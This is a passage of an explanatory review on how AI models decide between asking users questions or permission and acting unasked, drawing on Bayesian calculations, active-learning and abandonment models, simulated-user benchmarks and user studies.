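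where "Omar" is short for "Ines is like Omar". The last fraction is 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, so one yes moves the assistant from 50% to 51.9% confidence. To be 95% sure it needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 40 yeses in a row. It does need to be nearly that sure, because with these utilities an unasked move beats asking only when the probability that Ines is like Omar is above 93.3%.

Even if Ines is like Omar, the chance that she says yes 40 times in a row is 30%. A single refusal multiplies the odds that she is like Omar by 0.03/0.10, which cancels the effect of about 16 yeses. Allowing for occasional refusals, the assistant would need roughly 80 requests on average. If Omar and Lena approved requests at exactly the same rate, no number of requests would show which of them Ines is like.

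Suppose the assistant asks directly and gets the right answer 80% of the time. Omar says "just do it" in 80% of cases and Lena in 20%, so each "just do it" multiplies the odds that the user is like Omar by 4. Two such answers raise the probability to 94.1%, and three raise it to 98.5%, making them better evidence than 40 approvals.

An error rate of 20% is a guess, but people do grant standing permissions by mistake. In the study by Wu and colleagues, when participants wrongly believed that an imaginary assistant needed the data it requested, they chose "always" 30.2% of the time.

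Suppose the assistant guards against these errors by asking the direct question up to three times, stopping at the first no, and moving check-ins unasked only after three yeses. On average it asks 1.84 questions, loses a total of 5.5 by doing so, and gains 0.4 on each later clash. It now takes 14 clashes instead of 3 to make up the loss, which is no faster than moving the check-in unasked and watching the reaction. That comparison favors moving it unasked, since it assumes that Ines's reaction is unmistakable. Still, most of the direct question's advantage depends on getting a reliable answer the first time.

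The calculation also treats the three answers as independent. If Ines takes "these" to mean only her check-ins with Tomasz, she will probably do so every time, and the assistant will learn little more from three answers than from one. It would learn more by naming a different meeting or by asking again after a few weeks.

### Choosing the question

Tolerance for initiative is usually a matter of degree, so the assistant has to distinguish between more than two possibilities. Suppose each action has a place on a 16-step scale of stakes, from filing a newsletter at step 1 to sending money at step 16. Ines accepts unprompted actions up to some cut-off, and every cut-off from 1 to 16 is equally likely.

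The assistant could climb the scale, asking about step 2, then step 3, and so on until she says no, which takes up to 15 questions and 8.4 on average. Or it could halve the range each time, which always takes 4 questions. It would ask about step 9 first and, if she says no, about step 5, then about step 3 or step 7 depending on her answer. Researchers in active learning use a more general method, generalized binary search, which picks the question likely to rule out the most probability. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) explains that this method performs close to the best possible plan when answers are reliable.

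Halving works much better with questions than with actions. If Ines's cut-off is 3, a question about step 9 does no harm, but an unasked action at step 9 would be serious overreach. To overstep by no more than one step, an assistant that learns by acting has to move up one step at a time. The assistant can safely ask about actions that would be too risky to try without permission, an advantage of asking that the example of Omar and Lena leaves out.

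Wrong answers slow the search down. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are wrong, each one carries at most

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, a quantity that appears in the bounds in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013). One bit is the information in a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When 20% of answers are wrong, each carries 0.28 bits. To be 95% sure of Ines's cut-off, the assistant would then need more than 12 questions on average, however well it chose them.

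The usual remedy is to keep a probability for every possible cut-off and ask about the median. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes this method and mentions that wrong answers and non-answers may become more frequent near the true cut-off, which is where halving concentrates the questions. Ines knows that she doesn't care about newsletters and would never let the assistant pay an invoice, but she may answer differently on different days about a colleague's check-in.

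### Informative questions and useful ones

Halving is a way of maximizing expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty that an answer brings. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define it, leaving out some notation, as

$$I(G;A\mid Q)=\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G)-H(G\mid Q,A)\big]$$

$G$ is what the user wants, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the answer. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is 4 bits when 16 cut-offs are equally likely and 0 once the assistant knows the right one.

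A question can have an unpredictable answer but no information gain. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of a system trying to learn someone's taste in films that asks about their favourite ice cream. The system can't predict the answer, but the answer tells it nothing about films. A question can also sound sensible without being informative. Deng and colleagues trained a small language model to ask questions in simulated customer-service tasks, and rewarded it when an answer made the customer's true goal more probable. The model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent it was helping completed 17.8% of the tasks, up from 15.4% with no questions. When they instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, the model asked 2.9 questions per task and the agent's success rate fell to 13.2%.

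Ranking questions by information gain can still put them in the wrong order, because the assistant may not need most of the information. Suppose the assistant has only one action to decide about, moving a check-in, which is at step 4. Moving it without asking is worth +10 if Ines's cut-off is 4 or higher and −20 if it is lower, and asking is worth 8.

| Question | Information gain | Benefit per later clash |
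|---|---|---|
| "May I do things at step 9 unasked?" | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| "May I do things at step 4 unasked?" | 0.70 bits | 1.6 |

If Ines says yes to step 9, the assistant knows that step 4 is acceptable too. If she says no, there is still a five-in-eight chance that step 4 is acceptable, but that is too low to justify acting without asking, so the assistant keeps asking. Either answer to a question about step 4 would establish whether that step is acceptable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which only accurate beliefs are rewarded, asking questions carries no penalty, and acting provides no information.

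Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, group hypotheses into decision regions, each containing all the hypotheses for which one particular action would succeed. The assistant can stop asking questions once all the remaining hypotheses lie in a single region. Regions can overlap. Asking permission is tolerable for both Omar and Lena, so the assistant needs to know which of them Ines resembles only if it is going to stop asking permission.

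Golovin and colleagues constructed a case in which halving performs badly. Suppose Ines has 20 weekly meetings, exactly one of them is untouchable, and each is equally likely to be the one. A client wants the slot of her check-in with Tomasz. Asking whether that check-in is the untouchable meeting is enough to decide whether to give the client the slot. But a question about any of the other 19 meetings rules out just as much probability on average, so generalized binary search ranks all 20 questions equally. It could take about ten questions to reach a decision.

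They also found that picking the question with the highest value of information can fail if the assistant considers one question at a time. For example, after one yes to the direct question, which has an 80% chance of a right answer, the assistant is 80% sure that Ines is like Omar, which is below the 93.3% it needs. No single answer can change what it does, so the first question has no value, however many clashes lie ahead. Three answers together can, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask the first one. Golovin and colleagues avoid this by having the program consider every pair of hypotheses that call for different decisions and pick the question likely to separate the most pairs, weighted by their probability.

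To find the value of each question, the assistant has to know which decision the answer is for. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test that turns each decision into an optimization problem, so that a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best choice. A personal assistant in its first week has no list of decisions to work from. But *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that information can be worth pursuing before anyone has specified a decision that depends on it. So the assistant may reasonably begin with a broad question about Ines's tolerance and ask narrower ones once it knows which jobs recur.

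### Suggestions never made

An assistant sees reactions only to the suggestions it makes. Suppose Ines has 100 clashes in a year. The assistant suggests a move in the 20 cases where it is most confident, and she accepts 18. Its acceptance rate is 90%, but it has learned almost nothing about the other 80 clashes, where she might have accepted most of the moves or none. If it treats the high rate as proof that it suggests the right things, it will keep making no suggestions in cases like those 80. The assistant also loses feedback once Ines grants a standing permission. She no longer approves or refuses each move, so it hears from her only if she notices something wrong and complains.

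Cao and Sun (2019), in *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue*, deal with this problem for a company that sends messages to customers. They estimate a message's appeal from the people who actually saw it, and leave out people who left before it appeared. Their algorithm then adds a bonus to the estimate, which is larger for messages that few people have seen:

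$$\hat u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the share of viewers who accepted message $i$, $T_i$ is the number who saw it and $t$ is the number of customers so far. A rarely seen message therefore looks better than the evidence justifies, and the company tries it. This corrects undue caution, but it needs many customers. In simulations with 30 messages, the algorithm often found the best sequence within 25,000 customers when every message was unpopular. When some messages were more popular and the best sequence could be longer, the algorithm was still improving after 100,000.

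One user can't supply nearly that much data, especially about risky actions. *Optimizing recommendations under abandonment risks* (2023) gives the example of a user who has a 90% chance of leaving if a platform shows them three advertisements. The platform can expect to try this at most 1.11 times, far too few to learn from. An assistant therefore has to learn about its riskiest actions from other users or by asking questions.

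### What a dismissal reveals

When Ines dismisses a suggestion, she may not want the move, she may be busy, or she may have cleared the note without reading it. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that she wants this kind of help, and she leaves 40% of its notes unread. When she does read a note, she always dismisses it if she doesn't want the help, and dismisses it a quarter of the time if she does, because the moment is wrong. Unread notes count as dismissed, so she dismisses 55% of wanted suggestions and 100% of unwanted ones. By Bayes' rule, a dismissal lowers the probability that she wants the help to about 35%. An assistant that treated the dismissal as a refusal would lower it nearly to zero.

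The assistant can learn more from a dismissal if it can tell whether Ines opened the note. A dismissal after reading lowers the probability to 20%, while an unread note leaves it at 50%. More dismissals add information only if they have separate causes. If Ines never looks at the panel where the notes appear, a hundred dismissals are no more informative than one.

None of this yet describes how much initiative she wants. She may have dismissed the note because she didn't want the move, or because she thought the assistant should have just made it. So someone who dismisses a note may want either less initiative or more.

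*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a system learns from reactions it has misread. A small language model did simulated shopping tasks by day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the user's reaction. The simulated users were often polite about failures. One version of the judge mistook their thanks for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and silence and vague replies were not used for training. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined because they had too few examples to learn from, and by day 60 they were no better than a model that judged its own work.

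So an assistant that ignores ambiguous reactions avoids false lessons but may learn too few true ones. It also can't learn from a reaction what the user doesn't know. In a second test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the system had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the system. This is a reason for Ines's assistant to give less weight to a cheerful reply when she hasn't looked at what it did unasked.

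### When one mistake ends the relationship

Probes can also use up the user's patience. *Learning with Abandonment* (Schmit and Johari, 2018) models a platform that chooses a level of activity $x$ for a user each day, such as how many notifications to send. The user has a hidden limit $\theta$. If $x$ exceeds $\theta$, the user leaves for good. Otherwise the platform earns $r(x)$ and chooses again the next day. The platform knows the distribution $F$ of limits across users, but not this user's limit.

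It would seem natural to start low and creep upward until the user is nearly fed up. Schmit and Johari prove that this is a mistake. The best plan is to choose one level and never change it, namely the one that maximizes

$$r(x)\,\big(1-F(x)\big)$$

which is the day's reward times the share of users who would tolerate it. To see why, suppose the best plan were to choose a low level on Monday and a higher one on Tuesday. Tuesday's choice matters only for users who are still there, so the higher level must be the best choice for people who tolerate Monday's level. But Monday's choice also matters only for those people, since everyone else leaves on Monday under either plan. The platform might as well have started at the higher level. By surviving Monday, the user has told it nothing that changes the plan.

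If limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward equals $x$, the best level is 0.5. Half of the users leave on the first day, and the average reward is 0.25 a day. The platform in this model can't ask users questions. If it could ask each user their limit and get a truthful answer, it would keep everyone and double the average reward to 0.5 a day, even though probing by action is worthless here.

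The result depends on the user's limit staying fixed. Schmit and Johari also consider users whose limit changes at random every day. The best plan is still a constant level, but a lower one, because each day brings a new risk of losing the user. With the same numbers, and each day worth 90% of the one before, the best level is about 0.24. If one bad day could end the relationship, an assistant should therefore take much less initiative with someone whose tolerance depends on their mood.

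In a gentler version of the model, a user whose limit the platform exceeds may stay, and the platform learns that it went too far, so probing is worthwhile. The best plan roughly halves the range of possible limits with each try, then stops early and settles for a level already found to be safe. Schmit and Johari call this partial learning. With someone whose limit is 0.9, the platform never gets close to 0.9, because the remaining gain isn't worth the risk. It stops early even if users never leave, since each failed attempt still loses a day's reward. The best first move is bolder than the constant plan when users are likely to forgive, and more cautious when they are likely to leave and the future matters a lot.

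Moving Ines's check-in fits the forgiving version, and emailing her client is closer to the unforgiving one. Even with check-ins, partial learning means the assistant will keep asking about some moves she would have allowed.

### How many questions, and how far apart

Cao and Sun model annoyance with the messages themselves. A customer sees one message at a time and can accept it, skip it or leave the platform. Accepting message $i$, which happens with probability $u_i$, earns the company $r_i$ and ends the sequence. After each unwanted message the customer leaves with probability $p$, which costs the company $c$. The company should include a message only if

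$$r_i u_i > c\,p\,(1-u_i)$$

or in words, if the expected reward exceeds the expected cost of driving the customer away. Suppose a welcome suggestion is worth 10 to Ines, and losing her, because she turns suggestions off for good, costs 100. If each unwanted suggestion has a 2% chance of making her do that, the assistant should make only suggestions that she has at least a 17% chance of accepting. If the chance is 5%, the minimum rises to 33%.

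The company should send the remaining messages in order of this score:

$$\frac{r_i u_i-c\,p\,(1-u_i)}{1-(1-p)(1-u_i)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the message ends the sequence, by acceptance or departure. In one example, $p=5\%$ and the assistant has two messages for Ines. One is a reminder worth 10, which she accepts half the time. The other is an offer to cancel an unused subscription, worth 30, which she accepts a fifth of the time. The reminder has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 against 2, but the subscription offer has the higher score and goes first. She will probably skip it, and the assistant can still show her the reminder. This order depends on her stopping after she accepts something. If she keeps reading, putting the reminder first is better by a tiny margin.

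In this model, spacing out unwanted suggestions doesn't make a user less likely to turn suggestions off. Patience is memoryless, so the tenth unwanted suggestion is no more likely to drive someone away than the first. If each one has a 2% chance of making Ines turn suggestions off, 20 of them give a 33% chance, whether they arrive in a day or over a year. The assistant can reduce the risk only by making fewer unwanted suggestions.

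Spacing questions out helps only if the user's patience recovers between them. *Optimizing recommendations under abandonment risks* includes a patience level that can fall or rise by one after each message. In *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, the chance of leaving depends on the user's past experience as well as the current item. If Ines could tolerate three pointless questions at a time and forgave one each day, she could tolerate one a day indefinitely, but seven in a morning would exhaust her patience. Only experiments with people can show how fast patience recovers, or whether it does.

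Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, assume that users become more likely to stop answering with each question in a conversation. Their simulated user has a limit of $B$ questions and answers no more than $b$ of them with probability $(b/B)^{1.5}$. With a limit of 15, the user has a 2% chance of stopping after the first question, and a user who has answered eight has a 10% chance of stopping there. An assistant facing such a user should ask its most valuable questions first. Pranav M R and colleagues expected a model to learn this by training with impatient users, but the training didn't clearly help. When tested with impatient simulated users, the model trained on them recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for a model trained on users who answered everything.

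In all these models, tired users leave or stop answering, but they may also keep answering without thinking, as people do once a prompt becomes routine. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. Suppose Ines approves half of her permission requests by reflex and considers the other half as before. She now says yes 98.5% of the time if she is like Omar, and 95% if she is like Lena. The assistant needs 82 yeses in a row, instead of 40, to be 95% sure which of them she is like. If she also answers the direct question by reflex half the time, it needs 8 yeses instead of 3. Asking more often is likely to make more of her answers reflexive, so the assistant needs more of them.

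## Tests with simulated users: whether agents ask well and remember the answers

To benefit from these calculations, a real assistant has to notice what it doesn't know, ask about it, and still act on the answer a month later. Researchers can test these skills with simulated users. Most of the tests published in 2026 required the agent to find out what a user wanted done, but a few required it to learn how the user wanted to be treated during the task, including how much the agent should do without asking.

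### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information agent on four tasks. The first two were the animal-guessing game, with 100 possible animals, and its medical version, with 15 possible diseases and records of real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would pick. In the fourth, it shopped in a simulated store after the researchers deleted details from the request, so that "a red Adidas T-shirt, size medium" might become "a T-shirt".

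Each competing agent followed one of four rules: never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, ask when unsure, or ask until its confidence reached a set level. The researchers tuned them separately for each task and penalty per question, an advantage no deployed assistant would have. The value-of-information agent needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows its scores on the two guessing games combined, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model.

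| Cost of a question | Best competitor | Competitor's score | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The agent asks only when it expects to gain, so a score below zero means its questions were less useful than it predicted. When the penalty for asking was highest, it would have done better to ask nothing. An assistant with this fault would do worst with the users who most dislike questions.

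Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where it cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given descriptions of some users as examples, it satisfied 58.8% of those users' preferences and 56.0% of new users' preferences. An earlier model, fine-tuned to ask questions in this kitchen, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

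In this test, the penalty for each question was 0.0005, and the reward for satisfying every preference was 1. REVOIR therefore asked few questions because its estimated benefit from asking more was small, and the penalty for bothering the user had almost no effect.

The same researchers also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for the reasoning. When the simulated user could not correct its answer, REVOIR's best score was 0.55 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions. When the user could correct it, REVOIR scored 0.56 to 0.57 with only two to four questions and corrections in total, because it estimated that asking first often added nothing. None of the other methods made this adjustment. A version of REVOIR designed to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not that would improve the answer, scored 0.58 but needed 6.9 questions and corrections.

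Letting a model reason for longer did not improve its judgment about when to ask. Above low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions about the ambiguous requests. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer without checking whether it had understood the request.

### Answers that come too late

An agent can ask a good question at the wrong time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 versions of tasks with some information missing. They stopped the agent from asking and inserted a user message with the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task would normally take. This let them measure how much an answer helped at each point, regardless of how well the agent asked questions.

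The table shows how often an agent solved the task at least once in three tries. The missing information was either the goal (what the user wanted produced) or an input (which data to use). MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

| Missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
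| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the short tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% was useless. Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait until about halfway. The evidence is thin, since in the tool tasks an answer about inputs after 30% or 50% of the work raised the success rate by only 3 points. In the code repairs, even very late answers helped a lot. In the third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the models mostly failed even with full information, and timing made little difference. Asking early is still the safer habit, but the steep decline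 in the value of learning the goal comes from only 18 combinations of task and model.

One weakness of permission requests is that they usually come just before an action, when most of the work is done. Suppose Ines asks for a quarterly report and means the fiscal quarter, but the assistant writes one for the calendar quarter. If it asks permission to send the report, she can stop the wrong version from going out. A clarifying question at the start would also have kept the assistant from writing the wrong version.

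Gulati and colleagues then let three models from late 2025 ask questions at any point, in 100 sessions of office work each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked far more questions than Claude but solved only 3% of its tasks, while Claude solved 11%. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the extra questions did harm.

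### Questions about the wrong facts

*From Questions to Decisions* measures whether agents ask about the facts that matter. It uses 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling door-to-door rides for two vehicles. A simulated operator, the person in charge, knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one case, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan, so an agent that has thought about its plan should ask about vehicle 1. The operator answers only specific questions, so the agent can't just ask whether there is anything else it should know.

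Four models took the test, and the strongest was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the model, 58% to 98% of the first plans were impossible to carry out. When the models had all the facts from the start, the figure was 5% to 28%, so most of the failures came from missing facts. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. On 17 larger tasks, they showed almost no preference for the facts that mattered, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of those facts despite asking roughly 11 questions per task.

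The agents could revise a plan up to twice if the operator rejected it, so submitting a plan worked much like a permission request. Rejections helped every model. On a scale from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an impossible one, the models' average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 before revision and from 0.42 to 0.62 after. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task and still improved from 0.98 to 0.62, because it could learn from a rejection that something was wrong with the plan, and often which part.

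### Learning how a user wants to be treated

All these tests cover users' preferences about outcomes, not about how much initiative an agent should take. An agent could do well in all of them and still ask Ines to approve each newsletter it files.

PrefIx, the test environment of Li and colleagues, covers 14 aspects of how an agent deals with its user, such as how often it asks for confirmation. Each aspect has two or three settings, 31 in all. A simulated user prefers one of these settings and reveals it only through how they talk and react. Before the task, some agents received a sample of earlier conversation containing such hints, along with an instruction to infer the user's preference from it. Others received neither. The sample and instruction raised the match between the agents' behaviour and the user's preference from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, a gain of 18.5%. Ratings of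 the user's experience rose by 7.6%.

The gains were smaller for preferences about strategy and initiative than for preferences about how much of its work the agent shows. Some of the improvement may come from the instruction rather than the sample, because the researchers changed both at once. The four language models being tested also served as the judges. Their combined ratings agreed moderately to well with those of five volunteers, who rated 20 of the interactions.

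PrefIx gives the agent a short sample that is sure to contain the evidence, whereas Ines's assistant would have to find it in months of conversation about other things. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second test, MemPABench, designed around that problem. Each of four simulated users works with an assistant for 99 sessions, set over four months of the user's life. The 14 aspects now include how much the assistant does alone, whether it makes contact unprompted, and how it requests missing information. Each user has one setting for work and one for private life on every aspect, so the assistant has 28 settings to learn per user. The two settings differ in about a third of cases.

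The researchers modelled the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. They took the settings from transcripts where they could and chose the rest themselves. They disguised the characters because a model could correctly guess 53% of the settings when the characters were identifiable, but 46% when they were disguised.

Each session leads up to one choice, such as how much autonomy to take. The assistant explicitly picks a setting, and a separate program carries it out, for example by holding an action until the user approves. The user never names the setting they want and only reacts to what the assistant did. Later sessions build on the result. Most settings come up in three sessions. Five times per user, the assistant does something that has a bad consequence, and the user changes their mind. Someone whose assistant sent a message too soon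 might want to approve such messages from then on. At the end, the researchers test every setting three times. The assistant can use its memory but has no transcripts of earlier sessions.

### What the assistants remembered

Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with four models. One system is a file of notes that the assistant reads in full every time. The other three (Simple RAG, Mem0 and MemOS) store past messages, or facts extracted from them, and search for entries that resemble the user's current message. For comparison, they also tested the models with either no memory or the right setting in their instructions. The table gives averages over the four models. The third column counts only cases where the user's work and private settings differ, and the assistant has to get both right. The last column counts only settings that changed, and the assistant has to be right both before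 and after the change.

| Memory | Right setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Picking at random would give the right setting 45.2% of the time. After four months of reactions, the assistants with searchable memories did no better than an assistant that had never interacted with the user. The notes helped by only about 10 points.

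With every kind of memory, the models had more trouble following preferences about what the assistant does, such as whether it asks before acting or takes a step nobody requested, than preferences about how its replies read. With no memory, they did worse than chance on preferences about what the assistant does, so their default behavior conflicted with what these four users wanted.

The searchable memory systems often stored the right evidence but failed to retrieve it. While at work, one user objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and all four systems stored the objection. When the assistant next had to decide how readily to contact this user at work, only the file of notes gave it the objection, and with the notes, it chose correctly. Simple RAG retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the other two retrieved only records of past events. In a larger sample, the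 searches supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the notes. The searches use the user's latest message as the query, and a message about a budget, for example, has little in common with an old complaint about being interrupted.

The notes had the opposite fault. The assistant read all of them every time, so it applied preferences where they didn't belong. One user asked the assistant, in a private session, to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted several topics organized together. The assistants with notes carried a setting from one context into the other in 27% of the cases where the user wanted different settings in each. There were only 18 such cases among the four users, so the exact figure is uncertain. If Ines's assistant made the same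 mistake, it might treat permission to move her work check-ins as permission to rearrange dinner with her sister.

The bottom row of the table shows that the models almost always picked the right setting once the preference was in their instructions, which suggests that asking users directly can work well. An assistant could ask, "Should I move internal check-ins without asking in future?", and save the answer as a standing permission that it reads every time. It would then not need to infer the preference from the user's past reactions, but it would have to record that the permission covers only internal check-ins.

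Even an assistant that picks the right setting may not act on it. For five of the settings, assistants that had picked correctly behaved accordingly in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the other settings. Two of the five were about how to collect missing information. For those, the assistants tended to ask too little and assume the rest, although they had just chosen the setting that called for more careful questions.

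### Starting from a thousand invented people

An assistant has to start by guessing what a new user wants. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used simulated users to form that guess. They took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on US census statistics and had a language model write a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, an assistant proposed doing something, and the simulated person judged the proposal, explained why, and described what they would have preferred. The researchers sorted these reactions into five categories, one of which is how much control the person keeps, as in "Always ask before purchases over $50". This gave them about 100,000 examples.

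Xuan and colleagues trained a small model on the examples that can run on the user's own device. It adapts to its user from simple feedback, which strengthens or weakens internal signals for each category of preference while the model itself stays fixed. In simulations, training on the categories improved its decisions about when to step in, and adapting this way worked about as well as retraining the model on feedback. They also tested the assistant with 34 people in scenarios. Participants preferred the personalized responses more often, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. These results are encouraging, but better timing or tone could produce the same ratings without the assistant having learned how much initiative each person wanted.

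To check the invented preferences, five people rated a sample of 600. They judged 67% of them usable for training, 25% borderline and 8% unusable. This shows that most of the preferences are believable, which is easier to achieve than getting their frequencies right. For example, it is equally believable that an office manager does or doesn't want to approve every calendar change. To estimate at the start how likely Ines is to be like Lena, who wants to approve each move, the assistant needs to know how common such people are. A simulated population can't establish that unless someone checks it against real people's answers.

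### Costs and reactions that the tester makes up

The researchers also set the penalty for asking a question. The agent that Dong and colleagues tested clearly does better than staying silent when the penalty is 0.05, but worse when it is 0.20. The simulation doesn't show which penalty is closer to Ines's experience on a busy Tuesday. Gulati and colleagues provided answers without a penalty. In *From Questions to Decisions*, an agent can exchange up to 15 messages with the operator, also without penalty.

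Of the simulated users in these tests, those in MemPABench come closest to losing patience. They keep notes on the assistant and may be sharper when it repeats a mistake they have already corrected twice, but they return for all 99 sessions however badly it behaves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did try an inattentive simulated user, and REVOIR coped well, but they had to decide how an inattentive user would behave. An agent that asks permission for everything will probably look better in simulation than in use, because it gets a considered answer every time and nobody starts approving requests unread or switches it off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't capture long-term trust or frustration.

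For the same reason, these tests can't show how much a real reaction reveals. In MemPABench, two people checked a sample of the simulated users' reactions and found that 99.3% conveyed the intended preference. Real users often dismiss a suggestion without hinting at why. The assistants in MemPABench failed to learn even from unusually clear reactions, so the same memory systems would probably do no better with Ines.

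*From Questions to Decisions* is the only one of these tests to measure the gap between simulated and real users directly. Nineteen people took the operator's place in 79 sessions, with the hidden facts shown on screen. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left the fact out 7% of the time. The final plans were about equally good, partly because the agent could keep asking and revising.

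The gap matters more for an assistant that learns from corrections. In the earlier example, Ines wants her check-in in one of five free slots on Friday. The right slot is worth 10, and a question subtracts 2. If she leaves out the right time in 7% of her corrections, the assistant should guess rather than ask whenever a correction subtracts less than about 2.4. If she leaves it out in 43%, that limit falls to about 1.6, so an assistant tuned on simulated users would guess too often.

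The researchers used the human sessions to build a better simulated operator, which withholds the fact 48% of the time and writes replies about as long as people's. Others could use the same method to build simulated users that tire of questions or approve requests by reflex, but they would first have to measure how quickly people start to do so.

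## Experiments with people: how suggestions and questions are received

To find out how much people mind being asked, researchers have to test real people. Some of the earliest experiments also let an assistant use each user's reactions to learn what kind of help that user wanted.

### Learning whether to suggest, warn or stay quiet

Maes and Kozierok's fixed thresholds depend on how well an agent predicts what its user will do. An agent that is nearly certain Ines will move her check-in to Friday will always propose Friday. But she may want it only to point out the clash and let her resolve it. In *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2005) designed WoS, an algorithm that learns such preferences from people's reactions and chooses between a suggestion, a warning (which describes the problem without offering a solution) and doing nothing.

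After each contact, the agent records the situation, what it did and how the user reacted. If it warns Ines of a clash and she replies by asking for another time, WoS counts the warning as a failure, because she wanted a suggestion. If she neglects a suggestion, WoS counts that as evidence that she doesn't want suggestions in that situation. The program then searches its records for patterns, such as "when two of the user's own project meetings clash and the agent gives a warning, the user asks for a suggestion". It keeps a pattern if the reaction followed in at least 80% of matching cases, discards patterns that add little to a simpler one, and scores the rest:

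$$\text{certainty}=0.8\,S+0.15\,\frac{E^+}{E^++E^-}-0.05\,\frac{E^-}{E^++E^-}$$

$S$ is the share of the agent's records that fit the pattern. $E^+$ is the sum of these shares for related patterns that support it, and $E^-$ is the sum for those that contradict it. Once the certainty passes 0.5, the agent treats the pattern as a fact about its user and rechecks it from time to time.

This formula makes the agent slow to learn about uncommon situations. Even when every related pattern agrees, the certainty reaches 0.5 only if the pattern covers about 44% of the records. Suppose clashes with clients make up 30% of Ines's clashes, and she asks for a suggestion every time. The certainty is then 0.39, so the agent keeps ignoring her preference.

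Schiaffino and Amandi tested WoS with 30 people who used a calendar program, half with an agent that had the algorithm and half with one that didn't. After each piece of help, the researchers found out from the user whether it was the kind the user had expected. Over 14 sessions the agent with WoS improved, and it gave the right kind of help more often than the other agent. The published results are two curves without a statistical test, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

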